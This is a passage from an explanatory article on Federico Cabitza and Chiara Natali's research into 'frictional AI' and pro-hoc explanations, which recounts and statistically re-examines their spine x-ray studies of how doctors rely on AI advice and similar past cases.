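# Federico Cabitza on frictional AI and pro-hoc explanations

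## Why Cabitza wants decision support that slows people down

Frictional AI is a way of designing decision support, the software that helps people such as doctors reach a judgement. It adds some mental effort or delay so that users reflect before they decide, whereas designers usually try to make such software quick and effortless. Federico Cabitza, a computer scientist at the University of Milano-Bicocca, works on it with Chiara Natali, whose doctorate he supervised. In their two main tests, orthopaedists looked for fractures in x-rays of the spine.

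In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) use "frictional AI" as an umbrella term for AI systems that promote "reflection and critique rather than complacency or mindless reliance". The title is Han Solo's reply, in *The Empire Strikes Back*, to a robot that has just told him his slim chances of getting through an asteroid field. Cabitza and his colleagues take it as a cue for systems that help people think better without giving them probabilities or ready answers.

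### The trouble with ready answers

In the short run, a program that reads an x-ray and reports "fracture, 90%" may lead to overreliance, where doctors accept its advice when it is wrong. This comes from a tendency to follow automated advice uncritically, which psychologists call automation bias. Cabitza's studies measure it by counting the right answers that doctors change to wrong ones after seeing the program's advice. In the long run, such programs may also cause deskilling, where professionals gradually lose a skill because a machine does the work that exercised it.

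Cabitza and colleagues point out that the more accurate a system is, the more likely people are to rely on it too much. A doctor who has watched the software get fifty cases right has little reason to study the fifty-first closely. Doctors may also face an accusation of negligence if they overrule the software and turn out to be wrong, so agreeing with it can be safer for them even when it isn't safer for the patient.

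In 2024 Cabitza and his co-authors called this idea a conjecture "still in need of strong empirical confirmation". They argue for acting on it anyway as a precaution. They note that the idea already circulates in the fields where computer support looks most promising, and they argue that a risk-based approach, like that of EU regulation, requires designers to treat it as true until someone disproves it.

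That is an argument about who carries the burden of proof, and it gives no evidence that deskilling happens. It can also be used against friction, because the precaution harms the patient if software holds back an accurate verdict and the doctor then misses the fracture. The authors answer in part that friction is a milder step than giving up decision support altogether, and is supposed to keep most of its benefits. Only experiments can settle whether it does.

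### Why not just explain the answer?

The usual remedy for blind trust in AI is explanation. For example, a doctor opens a spine x-ray and sees the word "fracture" next to it, with a coloured patch over one vertebra to mark the part of the image that led to the verdict. The patch is a post-hoc explanation because it follows the AI's verdict and is meant to support it. The doctor can accept the verdict with more confidence if the patch covers a real crack, but should become suspicious if it covers a stray shadow.

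In decision-support software, the part that produces the explanation is often separate from the part that produces the verdict, so the explanation can be wrong even when the verdict is right. A convincing explanation can also persuade people to accept a bad verdict. Cabitza's group calls this the white-box paradox, because opening the AI's "black box" makes the decision worse.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, studied the reverse mismatch, good advice with a bad explanation. They gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, along with answers and explanations from a mock-up of ChatGPT. Thirteen of the answers were right, and six of those came with an explanation that agreed with the answer but missed the logic of the puzzle. In one puzzle, the correct answer was to discard the word "flowers" because the other words all named flowers. The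 mock-up gave that answer, but its explanation was that the other words were colours.

The students did clearly worse on those six puzzles than on the seven where both answer and explanation were sound, and the weakest performers were affected most. A randomly chosen score from the set with sound explanations would be higher than one from the other set about 79% of the time. The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the sets (p = .086), so they seem not to have noticed that anything was wrong.

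It is less clear why good advice should fail like this. The authors first describe an effect in which a bad explanation makes people distrust the advice and reject it. Later they describe students who were satisfied with the explanation and so never checked the advice. The second account doesn't explain the errors, because a student who simply accepted correct advice would have got the puzzle right. Distrust fits the errors better. The study is also small, and the good and bad explanations went with different puzzles, although the authors report that the puzzles with bad explanations were easier. In the *Don't be Fooled* (2024) experiment, which had 160 participants, wrong explanations attached to correct advice also did harm.

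### Who goes first

Explanations don't solve another problem, the order of events. In the x-ray example, the doctor saw the machine's answer, "fracture", before recording a judgement. This is an AI-first protocol. In a human-first protocol, the doctor records a judgement, say "no fracture", before seeing any machine support. The aim is to stop the machine's answer from pulling the doctor's own reading towards it.

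Human-first protocols also make it easier for researchers to study the machine's influence. When doctor and machine agree in an AI-first procedure, researchers can't tell whether the machine swayed the doctor or the doctor would have given the same answer alone. If the doctor records an answer before seeing the machine's, researchers can see whether the doctor then changed it and whether the new answer was better or worse.

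Cabitza and Natali go further and drop the AI verdict. A pro-hoc explanation instead presents evidence for each possible answer, and no verdict follows. They translate the Latin as "instead of that". For the spine x-ray, the evidence could be similar earlier x-rays, some with a fracture and some without, which the doctor has to compare with the new one.

### Where the idea came from

For decades interface designers worked towards the opposite goal. Steve Krug's bestseller on the subject is called *Don't Make Me Think*. Donald Norman, whose book *The Design of Everyday Things* did much to start that tradition, wanted technology to be pleasant and usable, but he also warned against making it too easy. He wrote that a task should be hard enough to hold a person's attention, but not so hard that it causes frustration and anxiety.

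In 1999 the software designer Alan Cooper called the difficulty "cognitive friction", meaning the resistance a mind meets when it deals with a complex system of rules. He mostly used the term to criticize bad design. Cabitza and colleagues read him alongside Norman and conclude that some of this resistance is worth having for certain tasks. Presumably it matters what the effort goes into, since a doctor struggling with a badly labelled menu is working harder without thinking more about the patient's spine.

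The case for deliberately adding friction owes a lot to the legal scholar Brett Frischmann and the philosopher Evan Selinger. In *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018) they argued that people may need some inefficiency to flourish, and proposed "programmed inefficiencies", sources of friction that designers add on purpose. Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle used "desirable inefficiency" for a similar idea, code that looks wasteful but protects some human value. These arguments are broader than Cabitza's. Someone who cares about human flourishing in Frischmann and Selinger's sense could favour friction even if it prevented no errors, whereas a hospital will probably want it to reduce errors.

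The psychology comes from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, which separates quick, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, analytic thinking (System 2). Cabitza and colleagues concede that this picture of the mind is simplistic. They use it to argue that overreliance results from software designed to encourage System 1 thinking, usually for efficiency, and is not an unavoidable product of human bias. They therefore hold designers, more than users, responsible for creating the conditions for careful judgement. One tool they mention is the "microboundary", a small obstacle or moment of reflection that interrupts automatic behaviour.

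### Four types of frictional AI

Natali's doctoral proposal, *Per Aspera ad Astra, or Flourishing via Friction* (2023), outlined this research. Building on it, Cabitza and colleagues sort frictional AI into four types, though they say the list is not exhaustive.

Cautious protocols give several options or none. The software might list a few candidate diagnoses with a confidence score for each. It might use conformal prediction, a statistical method that outputs a set of answers with a stated probability that the right one is among them. Or it might abstain because the case is too complex or too unlike its training data. For a yes-or-no question such as "is there a fracture?", conformal prediction can amount to abstaining, since a set that contains both answers gives the doctor no information. A design that abstains only when uncertain adds friction to the hard cases and still gives the doctor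 a plain verdict on an easy x-ray.

In a judicial protocol, the system presents arguments for two or more competing answers and the person decides between them, like a judge hearing two lawyers. One version uses two conversational agents, each designed to convince the doctor that its reading is right and the other's is wrong. Another uses two models. One might be built to miss as few fractures as possible and the other to raise as few false alarms as possible, so they would disagree on a doubtful x-ray. The risk is that the doctor chooses the more persuasive case rather than the truer one, which is the white-box paradox again, with two explanations instead of one. Cabitza's group has since run trials of the idea.

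Adjunct protocols make the process less dependent on the AI. The software can impose a waiting period or run slowly on purpose; researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. The authors also include the human-first protocol here, in which the doctor records an opinion before the AI gives a second one. They write that adjunct protocols may make AI-supported work "less effective than unaided" work, but they probably mean less efficient, since their examples are all about pace and order.

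Comparative protocols show the user similar past cases with their confirmed diagnoses. These may be the closest matches overall or the closest match for each possible answer, such as the most similar spine with a fracture and the most similar one without. The user then looks for how the new case resembles the old ones and how it differs. The authors think of the software as a kind of memory that doctors can consult, rather than an oracle. Doctors already learn this way, from cases in textbooks, articles and conference talks.

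The types can overlap, because waiting periods and second opinions concern when the machine comes in, while the other types mostly concern what it shows. The pro-hoc study, for example, combines the adjunct and comparative types, since the orthopaedists gave their own diagnosis and then saw similar cases without a verdict. The group's 2023 study fits the scheme less neatly because it paired similar cases with an AI verdict. The cases came after the verdict as a reflective explanation, meaning evidence intended to make the user ask whether the AI is reliable on the case at hand.

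Cabitza and colleagues also count some other people's designs as frictional AI. "Reflection machines" prompt users to examine how they make decisions. "Evaluative AI", which the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed, is very close to a pro-hoc explanation because it lays out evidence for and against a decision without making a recommendation.

### How the programme grew

Natali (2024), in *Frictional AI*, used the four types as the framework for her doctoral research. Natali, Frischmann and Cabitza (2024), in *Stimulating Cognitive Engagement in Hybrid Decision-Making*, describe the first edition of a workshop on this work, which they chaired in Malmö on 11 June 2024. The half-day event had eight accepted papers, and its topics extended well beyond x-rays. Researchers from Lund University presented a robot that delays its movements in a turn-taking game. Selinger discussed AI that helps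 doctors write more empathetic messages to patients, and wanted doctors to revise the drafts by hand. Regina de Brito Duarte and Joana Campos, from Lisbon, warned that too much friction could make people unduly sceptical, so that they ignore correct advice. Any favourable account of friction needs to address this risk.

The second workshop was a full day in Pisa on 10 June 2025, according to a notice from the International Society for Presence Research (ISPR, *Call*, 2025). Natali and Frischmann organised it with Mohammad Naiseh of Bournemouth University, and Cabitza sat on the programme committee. All four also wrote *Better AI with Designed Friction* (Natali, Naiseh and colleagues, 2025), a short research agenda for the main conference. They call for systems that balance usability and trust, and say they hope to help a dedicated research community form.

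By the workshop's third edition, Natali had moved to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. *Call for Abstracts* (Natali, 2026) lists Natali, Fabio Russo, Simon Fischer, Manni Cheung and Frischmann as organisers, but not Cabitza, and gives the place and date as Brussels, 7 July 2026. *Chiara, Giacomo and Tommaso at HHAI 2026* (2026), a news item from Natali's new research group, confirms that the workshop took place and included a talk on frictional interfaces for language models in science.

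Cabitza is still working on the subject. He and Natali wrote a separate workshop proposal with three colleagues in April 2026, *Human Agency and Skill in AI-Supported Work* (Fregosi, Fischer et al., 2026), which addresses cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a machine. In her doctoral thesis, also from 2026, Natali brings the group's studies together to argue that whether a model helps doctors depends not only on its accuracy but also, a good deal, on who sees what and in which order.

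## Similar cases in place of a verdict: the "Never tell me the odds" study

In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza and colleagues tested pro-hoc explanations on 16 orthopaedists, who looked for fractures in 18 spine x-rays. Ten were spine specialists and six were orthopaedic residents. Their accuracy rose slightly after they saw similar past cases, but chance could easily explain the increase. A recount of the results doesn't support some of the paper's stronger claims.

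### One trial, step by step

A doctor opens an online questionnaire and sees a single x-ray. The doctor decides whether it shows a fracture, then uses six-point scales to rate the difficulty of the case and their confidence in the diagnosis. The software records these answers before it offers any help.

It then searches a collection of past x-rays with confirmed diagnoses and picks the two closest matches that share the doctor's answer and the closest match with the opposite answer. A doctor who said "fracture" therefore sees two broken spines and one intact one, each labelled with its true diagnosis. The opposite case is included to make the doctor consider whether the first answer was wrong. The doctor compares all three with the new x-ray, gives a final diagnosis, and rates confidence again.

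The software never gives a verdict or a probability, and the doctor can't work one out by counting labels, because two of the three x-rays shown always have the label the doctor chose. But a doctor who starts out wrong sees two x-rays with the wrong label and one with the right label, and will feel confirmed in the mistake if they treat the labels as votes.

To find the closest matches, the software uses cosine similarity. It represents each x-ray as a list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and measures the angle between two arrows:

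cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two arrows that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. Their length makes no difference, so the lists (1, 2) and (2, 4), which point the same way, count as perfectly similar. The group chose this measure because it agreed best with people's ratings of similarity in an earlier study.

Similar images can still have different diagnoses. Two clinicians who co-wrote the paper reviewed some of the cases to see where the retrieval helped. Case 122 was a difficult one, with a break at the upper front corner of a vertebra. The software found an earlier case with the same kind of break, which gave the doctor something specific to look for. Case 65 had a type of fracture that barely shows on a plain x-ray and that hospitals normally confirm with a CT or MRI scan. The closest matches were intact spines, which could reassure a doctor who had missed the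 break. In case 81, the spine was intact but its closest match was fractured, which could lead to an unnecessary scan.

As case 65 suggests, the method probably helps least when the image shows little sign of the fracture, because the software searches with the same image that the doctor is struggling to read.

### What happened to the diagnoses

The 16 doctors made 288 decisions. They were right 78.8% of the time before they saw the similar cases and 80.9% afterwards (p = .53). They changed their minds only 16 times, 11 times from wrong to right and 5 times from right to wrong, so the number of errors fell from 61 to 55.

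Cabitza and colleagues call this effect small but positive. They add that explanations usually have small effects when researchers separate them from the AI's verdict. In an earlier study of theirs, with 12 physicians and 1,548 diagnoses, explanations for heart traces had an effect size of 0.08, compared with 0.05 in this study.

Their p-value comes from a test for two separate groups, but the same doctors read the same x-rays twice, so a paired test suits the data better. That test ignores the 272 answers that stayed right or stayed wrong and uses only the 16 that changed, which split 11 to 5. Sixteen tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 21% of the time, so the result is still not significant.

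### Specialists gained and residents did not

"Never tell me the odds" reports the changes in each group as percentages, which are precise enough to recover the counts. Specialists changed their minds in 12 of their 180 decisions (7%), and 2 of those changes (1.1% of decisions) were for the worse. Residents changed their minds in 4 of their 108 decisions (4%), and 3 of those changes (2.8% of decisions) were for the worse. The starting accuracies, .76 for specialists and .83 for residents, correspond to 43 and 18 errors, which add up to the published 61. The table is recalculated from these counts.

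| | Specialists | Residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 180 | 108 | 288 |
| Errors before similar cases | 43 | 18 | 61 |
| Changes from wrong to right | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Changes from right to wrong | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Errors after similar cases | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 76.1% to 80.6% | 83.3% to 81.5% | 78.8% to 80.9% |

"Never tell me the odds" gives the residents' rate of good changes as 9%, but one change in 108 is 0.9%. The intended figure must be 0.9%, because the paper also describes the specialists' rate, 5.6%, as six times higher.

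Oddly, the residents started out ahead. The authors suggest that they tried harder, since they spent about four minutes longer on the task and competed informally with one another. The paper gives p = .5 for the difference, but its test statistic of 2.1 corresponds to a p of about .05, so the .5 looks like another misprint. The residents then gained nothing, and the authors suspect this was because they fixated on their first answer.

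The study's best evidence that similar cases help is that the specialists made ten good changes and two bad ones. A paired test on those 12 changes gives p of about .04. However, this analysis selects the better of two small groups after seeing the results, and the test treats the changes as independent although some came from the same doctor or concerned the same x-ray. The specialists also had more errors to correct.

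### Mostly fewer false alarms

Sensitivity, the share of fractures that doctors find, went from .903 to .910. Specificity, the share of intact spines that they correctly call intact, went from .674 to .708. Neither change was significant. These figures are consistent with a set of nine fractured and nine intact spines, which would give 144 decisions for each group. If so, missed fractures fell from 14 to 13 and false alarms from 47 to 42.

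Five of the six errors avoided were false alarms. Cabitza and colleagues consider a missed fracture much more serious, because the patient may go untreated, whereas a false alarm usually leads to a further scan that corrects it. They recommend designing such software to reduce missed fractures first, which the similar cases hardly did in this small sample.

"Never tell me the odds" also reports that the number of positive cases correctly identified went from 177 to 173. That can't be right if only 144 decisions concerned a fractured spine. The two numbers match the total number of times doctors said "fracture", rightly or wrongly (130 + 47 before, 131 + 42 after). The authors speculate that similar cases make doctors more willing to risk saying "no fracture", despite the threat of a malpractice claim. Four fewer fracture calls in 288 decisions is little evidence for this.

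### Confidence and usefulness

The doctors' confidence rose slightly on average, but not significantly (p = .176). Among the decisions where it changed, it rose in 66% and fell in 34%, a significant difference (p = .0014). Confidence often rose when the diagnosis stayed the same.

"Never tell me the odds" treats the extra confidence as a sign of a positive overall impact. But extra confidence helps a patient only when the diagnosis is right, and 50 wrong diagnoses stayed wrong. The procedure may also have encouraged confidence regardless of the doctor's first answer, since two of the three x-rays always matched it.

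Doctors rated the usefulness of the similar cases after every decision. The average was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, and 62% of the ratings were in the upper half. The authors call this high, although the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. Ratings tended to be higher for cases that the doctors found harder.

Residents rated the help as more useful than specialists did (p = .010), although residents made two more errors with it and specialists made eight fewer. A hospital that chose software by asking doctors whether they liked it could therefore misjudge who benefits.

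### How many decisions to prevent one error?

To make the small effect easier to interpret, Cabitza and colleagues calculate a Number of Decisions Needed (NDN), meaning how many decisions doctors must make with the support to avoid one error. They base it on the "number needed to treat" in medicine, the number of patients who must receive a treatment for one more of them to benefit. The formula is:

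NDN = 1 / (2Φ(d/√2) − 1)

Here d is the effect size, the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(d/√2) is the chance that a randomly chosen result with support is better than a randomly chosen result without it. If support makes no difference, that chance is one half, the denominator is zero, and no number of decisions will prevent an error.

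This sort of conversion is useful when the outcome is a score, such as symptom severity, with no successes and failures to count. Even then it is approximate. In *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, Furukawa and Leucht (2011) tested the method on data from 4,278 patients in ten trials of schizophrenia drugs. In 56% of comparisons, its results overlapped with the numbers they counted directly.

Each diagnosis in the x-ray study is either right or wrong, so no conversion is needed. The doctors made 6 fewer errors in 288 decisions, or one fewer per 48 decisions. The authors give 50, but their formula gives about 35 for d = .05. The formula does reproduce their other values, such as 32 for confidence, where d is .056. The 50 may be the direct count, rounded.

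The larger problem is the figure for specialists. Cabitza and colleagues write that the system helped specialists avoid a potential mistake "every 6 aided diagnoses", which would mean 30 fewer errors in 180 decisions. The specialists made 8 fewer errors, which is one fewer for every 22 or 23 decisions.

The 6 follows correctly from the formula with d = .30. But that effect size seems to compare the doctors' average scores, whereas the .05 compares individual diagnoses. Average scores vary much less than single right-or-wrong answers, so the same gain in accuracy gives a larger effect size. If so, the 6 refers to doctors rather than decisions. The .30 also may not describe the specialists, because the study's test on the average scores of all 16 doctors implies an effect of that same size.

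An NDN for confidence is even harder to interpret, because a doctor who feels surer of the same diagnosis hasn't avoided an error. "Never tell me the odds" gives this NDN as 32 decisions for all doctors and 19 for specialists.

### The "technology impact" was not significant

The authors also support their case with a measure called technology impact, which they describe as "slightly positive and significantly so". They define it as the probability of a correct decision with support divided by the probability without it. For this study, that is 80.9% divided by 78.8%, or about 1.03. Their diagram, however, shows an odds ratio.

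Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, on how to measure the influence of AI on human decisions. Natali, Campagner and Cabitza set out the formula in *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy* (2024), which describes the group's online assessment tool. It compares the odds of an error without AI support with the odds of an error with it:

technology impact = [CER / (1 − CER)] × [(1 − AIER) / AIER]

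CER is the error rate without support, and AIER is the error rate with it. A value of 1 means no impact, and a higher value means support reduced errors. The published counts give (61/227) × (233/55), or about 1.14. The standard 95% confidence interval, about 0.76 to 1.71, includes 1, so the effect is not significant.

The simple ratio of probabilities isn't significant either, as expected, since "Never tell me the odds" had already compared the same two accuracies and found p = .53. The claim of significance is a mistake unless the paper's diagram used data that aren't in its table.

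### No comparison group

Even a clear improvement would have been hard to interpret, because every doctor went through the same procedure. Anyone who looks at an x-ray twice may notice something new, especially after rating how difficult it was. No group took a second look without seeing similar cases, so some or all of the 11 corrections might have happened anyway. A group that saw three past x-rays chosen at random would also have helped to check whether the similarity mattered.

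The study also had no group that received ordinary AI advice. The doctors had no advice to accept, so they couldn't show overreliance in the usual sense. "Never tell me the odds" concludes that pro-hoc explanations are among the kinds of frictional AI with the smallest risk of overreliance and deskilling, because doctors still have to interpret the images themselves. That argument from the design is reasonable, but the study did not measure a reduction in either. The five changes for the worse also suggest that similar cases can mislead people even without a verdict, though a second look alone might have caused some of them.

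A comparison with ordinary advice would also show what doctors lose when the software withholds its verdict. The group's own work suggests the loss could be considerable. For *Color Shadows 2*, Natali, Famiglini and colleagues (2023) asked 16 clinicians to read 18 spine x-rays alone, then again three weeks later with an AI verdict and a coloured map of the areas it was based on. Accuracy rose from 79% to 89%, and they found no evidence of automation bias. The AI alone was right only 77% of the time. That study also had no control group, and its procedure was different, so the two gains aren't directly comparable. Still, advocates of pro-hoc explanations need to explain the gap between a gain of ten percentage points and a gain of two.

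Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small and present it as exploratory. They wanted its effect sizes to help other researchers plan larger studies. They estimate that detecting the overall effect on accuracy would take about 6,000 decisions, some twenty times as many as they collected. For specialists they estimate 320, but that figure depends on the questionable effect size of .30.

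Cabitza still favours the approach. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) criticise the usual focus on post-hoc explanations and include relevant reference cases among the things AI should offer doctors instead. A larger trial would better estimate how much such cases help, but without a comparison group it couldn't separate their effect from that of a second look.

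## Similar cases that question the AI's verdict: the "Let me think!" study

The year before the pro-hoc study appeared, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Think!*, tested a form of friction that still shows the AI's verdict. Sixteen orthopaedists saw the verdict on each of 18 spine x-rays and gave a diagnosis. They then saw two similar x-rays, one the AI had classified correctly and one it had misclassified. This pair, called the reflective explanation, was meant to make the doctors question the verdict. Their accuracy did not improve. They rarely changed their diagnoses, and the changes were more often for the worse.

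### One trial, step by step

Suppose the AI's verdict is "fracture". In an AI-first protocol, the doctor sees this verdict before recording a diagnosis. It appears next to the new x-ray, with a coloured map of the areas that influenced it.

The software then searches x-rays that the AI has already classified and picks two close matches that the AI also labeled "fracture". One shows a fractured spine, and the other shows an intact spine that the AI misclassified. Each example comes with its own map. The doctor compares all three images and gives a final diagnosis.

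Both examples always have the same AI label as the new x-ray, but the label is right for one and wrong for the other. If the verdict is "no fracture", the doctor sees an intact spine that the AI labelled correctly and a broken one whose fracture it missed. Because the task is yes-or-no, the doctor always gets one fractured and one intact spine to compare with the new case, much as in the pro-hoc study. The main differences are that the AI has already given its verdict and that the examples draw attention to its mistakes.

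Cabitza and colleagues link frictional AI to "seamful design", which deliberately reveals the weak points that designers usually hide, so that people rely on a system neither too much nor too little.

*Let Me Think!* set the AI's accuracy at 78%, the average for 16 expert readers in an earlier study, who scored between 67% and 89%. On 18 x-rays, that means 14 right verdicts and 4 wrong ones. An average reader would have had no good reason to follow such an AI every time, or to ignore it.

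### What the coloured maps show

The coloured overlay is a pixel attribution map, a kind of heat map. One common way to make such maps is Grad-CAM, which the paper cites. An image-recognition network turns an x-ray into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM estimates how much the network's score for "fracture" would rise if the values in a grid rose, and uses the result as that grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids and replaces any negative values with zero:

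map = max(0, w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … )

Here each A is a grid and each w is its weight. The software stretches the result to the size of the x-ray and colours it, so the brightest areas are those that contributed most to the network's "fracture" output. The way the maps are generated and coloured affects what the doctor sees, and Famiglini (2024) compared several ways of doing both for this same task.

A map shows which areas of the image influenced the network's verdict, but not which features in those areas mattered. A bright patch on the edge of a vertebra could mark a crack, a shadow or a harmless irregularity in shape. Maps are probably even harder to interpret when the verdict is "no fracture", because there is no crack to highlight.

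Heat maps can still be a useful check. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 healthcare practitioners worked with an AI on chest x-rays. Written explanations led to significant overreliance, and adding heat maps reduced it.

In the reflective explanation, the maps could help a doctor recognise a repeated mistake. For example, if the AI once mistook the shadow of an overlapping rib for a fracture, and the bright patch on the new x-ray also lies over a rib shadow, the doctor has a specific reason to distrust the verdict.

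### Why two examples may leave the matter open

Natali's doctoral thesis illustrates two of the trials. The AI's verdict was "no fracture" in both, but it was right in the first and wrong in the second. According to the caption, the correctly classified example should have reassured doctors in the first trial, and the misclassified one should have made them cautious in the second. (The caption also describes the AI's mistake in the misclassified example as a false alarm. That looks like a slip, because an example with the label "no fracture" can only be wrong if the AI missed a fracture.)

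In both trials, doctors saw one success and one failure. They could only decide which example should guide them by judging which one the new x-ray resembled more. That is close to the question they had already tried to answer, whether this spine looks more like a broken one or an intact one. If a doctor can't tell, the two examples support opposite conclusions.

Showing one case the AI got right and one it got wrong could even make the AI seem right only half the time, when it was right on 78% of cases. The software would show the same mix for an AI that was right 99% of the time, as long as there was one similar case that the AI got wrong.

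A display that varied from case to case would be more informative. For example, the software could report how many of the ten most similar x-rays the AI got right. Doctors would then have a reason to trust a verdict more if the AI was right on all ten than if it was right on only five.

### What happened to the diagnoses

In her thesis, Natali reports that the doctors' accuracy fell slightly, but not significantly, after they saw the examples. They changed their diagnosis in about 4% of cases, more often from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The more experienced doctors made a disproportionate share of the harmful changes, and some of them had been right when they had only the AI's verdict and map. Natali writes that, judged on performance alone, the support was "at best, inconsequential", and at worst mildly misleading.

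About 12 of the 288 decisions (4%) changed, so even if every change had been for the worse, accuracy would have fallen by only about four percentage points. With exactly 12 changes, a paired test would have found a significant effect only if at least 10 went in the same direction. The study therefore gives little evidence that the examples did harm, and no evidence that they helped.

The experienced doctors' share of the harmful changes is just as uncertain, because it concerns only part of that dozen. They may also have started with more right answers, which would have given them more chances to change one to a wrong answer.

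The order of events may explain why so few doctors changed their minds. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which people, even physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. In the x-ray study, the doctors had already given a diagnosis with the AI's verdict in view before they saw any reason to question that verdict.

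Because the doctors didn't record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, the researchers could measure what the examples changed, but not how much overreliance there was for the examples to correct.

### Confidence and usefulness

The doctors' confidence did not change overall, but it tended to fall among the less experienced and rise modestly among the more experienced. Natali thinks this suggests that the two groups interpret the same ambiguous evidence differently. A beginner who sees that the AI has failed on a similar x-ray may conclude that the case is tricky, while a specialist may see why the AI failed and feel surer of their own reading. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with the fact that the experienced doctors made a larger share of the harmful changes.

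The doctors rated the support as moderately useful on average, and the more experienced doctors rated it significantly higher than the others did. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, suggests that withholding an AI's suggestions may help novices learn to reason independently but feel tedious to experts, who may be able to judge the advice directly. Experts might not have minded the reflective explanation because it withheld nothing and gave them more material for judging the AI.

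In the pro-hoc study, the residents rated the support higher, while the specialists gained from it. The roles were reversed here, but in both studies the group that liked the support more had the worse results with it. Two small studies can't establish a rule, but they are a further reason not to take a doctor's approval as evidence of better judgement.

### Is accuracy the wrong measure?

*Let Me Think!* ends by calling for more research into whether reflective explanations can lead to better-informed, more responsible decisions and preserve human agency. Natali argues in her thesis that the support is meant to counter automation bias and maintain doctors' skills and sense of responsibility over the years, rather than to get the most diagnoses right today. On this view, it makes sense that experienced doctors valued the examples even though their accuracy didn't improve, because the examples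 prompted them to treat the AI as a fallible colleague.

A hospital might reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy now if its doctors stayed better at catching the AI's mistakes for the next ten years. Research on medical reasoning has also found that reflection can improve diagnosis, so the hope has some basis.

But the study didn't follow the doctors over time, so it couldn't measure any of these benefits. It also didn't measure reflection itself. Doctors who found the examples useful may have thought harder about the AI's reliability, or they may just have enjoyed seeing where it had gone wrong.

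The argument for long-term benefits also came after accuracy had fallen slightly, and it could excuse almost any disappointing result. Since a rise in accuracy would have counted in favour of reflective explanations too, the claim needs a test that it could fail. Researchers could give two groups of doctors the same AI for a year, with reflective examples for only one group, and then have everyone read x-rays alone. They could also slip some wrong AI verdicts into the year's work and count how many each group caught. If the group with the examples did no better on either measure, that would count against the long-term claim.

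### Well-aimed and indiscriminate doubt

Doctors should doubt an AI mainly when its advice is wrong. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) define appropriate reliance as accepting an AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it isn't. Software could easily make doctors more doubtful by flashing "Are you sure?" after every verdict, but that would encourage them to doubt good and bad advice alike.

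An invented example shows how much it matters which verdicts doctors doubt. An AI reads 100 x-rays and gets 80 right. Two doctors accept every verdict at first, then each reverses ten. One chooses the ten indiscriminately, while the other mostly chooses verdicts that were wrong.

| | Indiscriminate doubt | Well-aimed doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts reversed (out of 80) | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong verdicts reversed (out of 20) | 2 | 8 |
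| Correct diagnoses before | 80 | 80 |
| Correct diagnoses after | 74 | 86 |

The two doctors overruled the AI equally often, but one lost six correct diagnoses by doing so and the other gained six.

More generally, let a be the AI's accuracy, w the share of its wrong verdicts that a doctor reverses, and r the share of its right verdicts that the doctor reverses. For a doctor who at first accepts everything, the change in accuracy is:

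change = (1 − a)w − ar

Doubt improves accuracy only if w/r, the doctor's chance of reversing a wrong verdict divided by the chance of reversing a right one, is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor must be more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong verdict as a right one. At 95% accuracy, the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely. Friction that helps with a mediocre AI could therefore reduce accuracy with a very good one, unless w/r rises as the AI improves.

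For the AI in the x-ray study, the threshold is about 3.5, so random doubt about its verdicts would have spoiled roughly three or four right answers for each wrong one it corrected. The doctors' changes were mostly harmful, as one would expect if their doubt poorly distinguished wrong verdicts from right ones. But a doctor may also have rightly overruled a wrong verdict at the first step, then adopted it after seeing the example where the AI was correct. In that case, the reflective explanation would have increased trust in bad advice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to count changes separately for right and wrong verdicts.

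Doubting good advice can do harm in practice too. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* is the title and main finding of a study of radiologists and novices.

To raise doubt more selectively, the software needs a signal that differs between reliable and unreliable verdicts. Cabitza and Parimbelli now recommend attaching cues to each piece of advice. One is a calibrated confidence score, meaning that verdicts scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Another is an alert when a case is unlike the AI's training data. Calibrated scores are odds, so recommending them is in slight tension with "Never tell me the odds", although the group's list of frictional designs already allowed for them when the software offers several answers.

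Doctors' own ratings could also help set the amount of friction, as Cabitza and colleagues suggest. In the pro-hoc study, diagnoses were more often right when doctors felt confident (a correlation of .48) and less often right when they found the case hard (−.39). For example, the software might show its past mistakes only when the doctor is unsure, and not in easy cases. This would spare doctors much pointless doubt, but it would miss the cases where doctor and AI are both confident and wrong.

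## Later and outside tests of the same idea

After the two studies with similar cases, Cabitza's group turned to judicial protocols, in which the software presents arguments for competing answers and the doctor decides between them. A small x-ray study had encouraging results, but a trial comparing the approach with ordinary AI advice has no reported results yet. Other researchers have shown that friction can make people accept bad advice less often, though several of their designs failed. Most of the experiments did not measure whether people also rejected good advice more often.

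### Two heat maps and no verdict

In *From Oracular to Judicial* (2025), Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues had eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists look for fractures in 18 spine x-rays chosen for their difficulty. Each doctor recorded a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw two heat maps of the same x-ray, one supporting "fracture" and the other supporting "no fracture". The doctor could then revise the diagnosis and the rating.

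Caterina Fregosi, a doctoral researcher in the group, describes the study in a summary of her project. In *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), she calls the maps "perorative" explanations because they are meant to persuade, like a lawyer's closing speech, and need not be factual.

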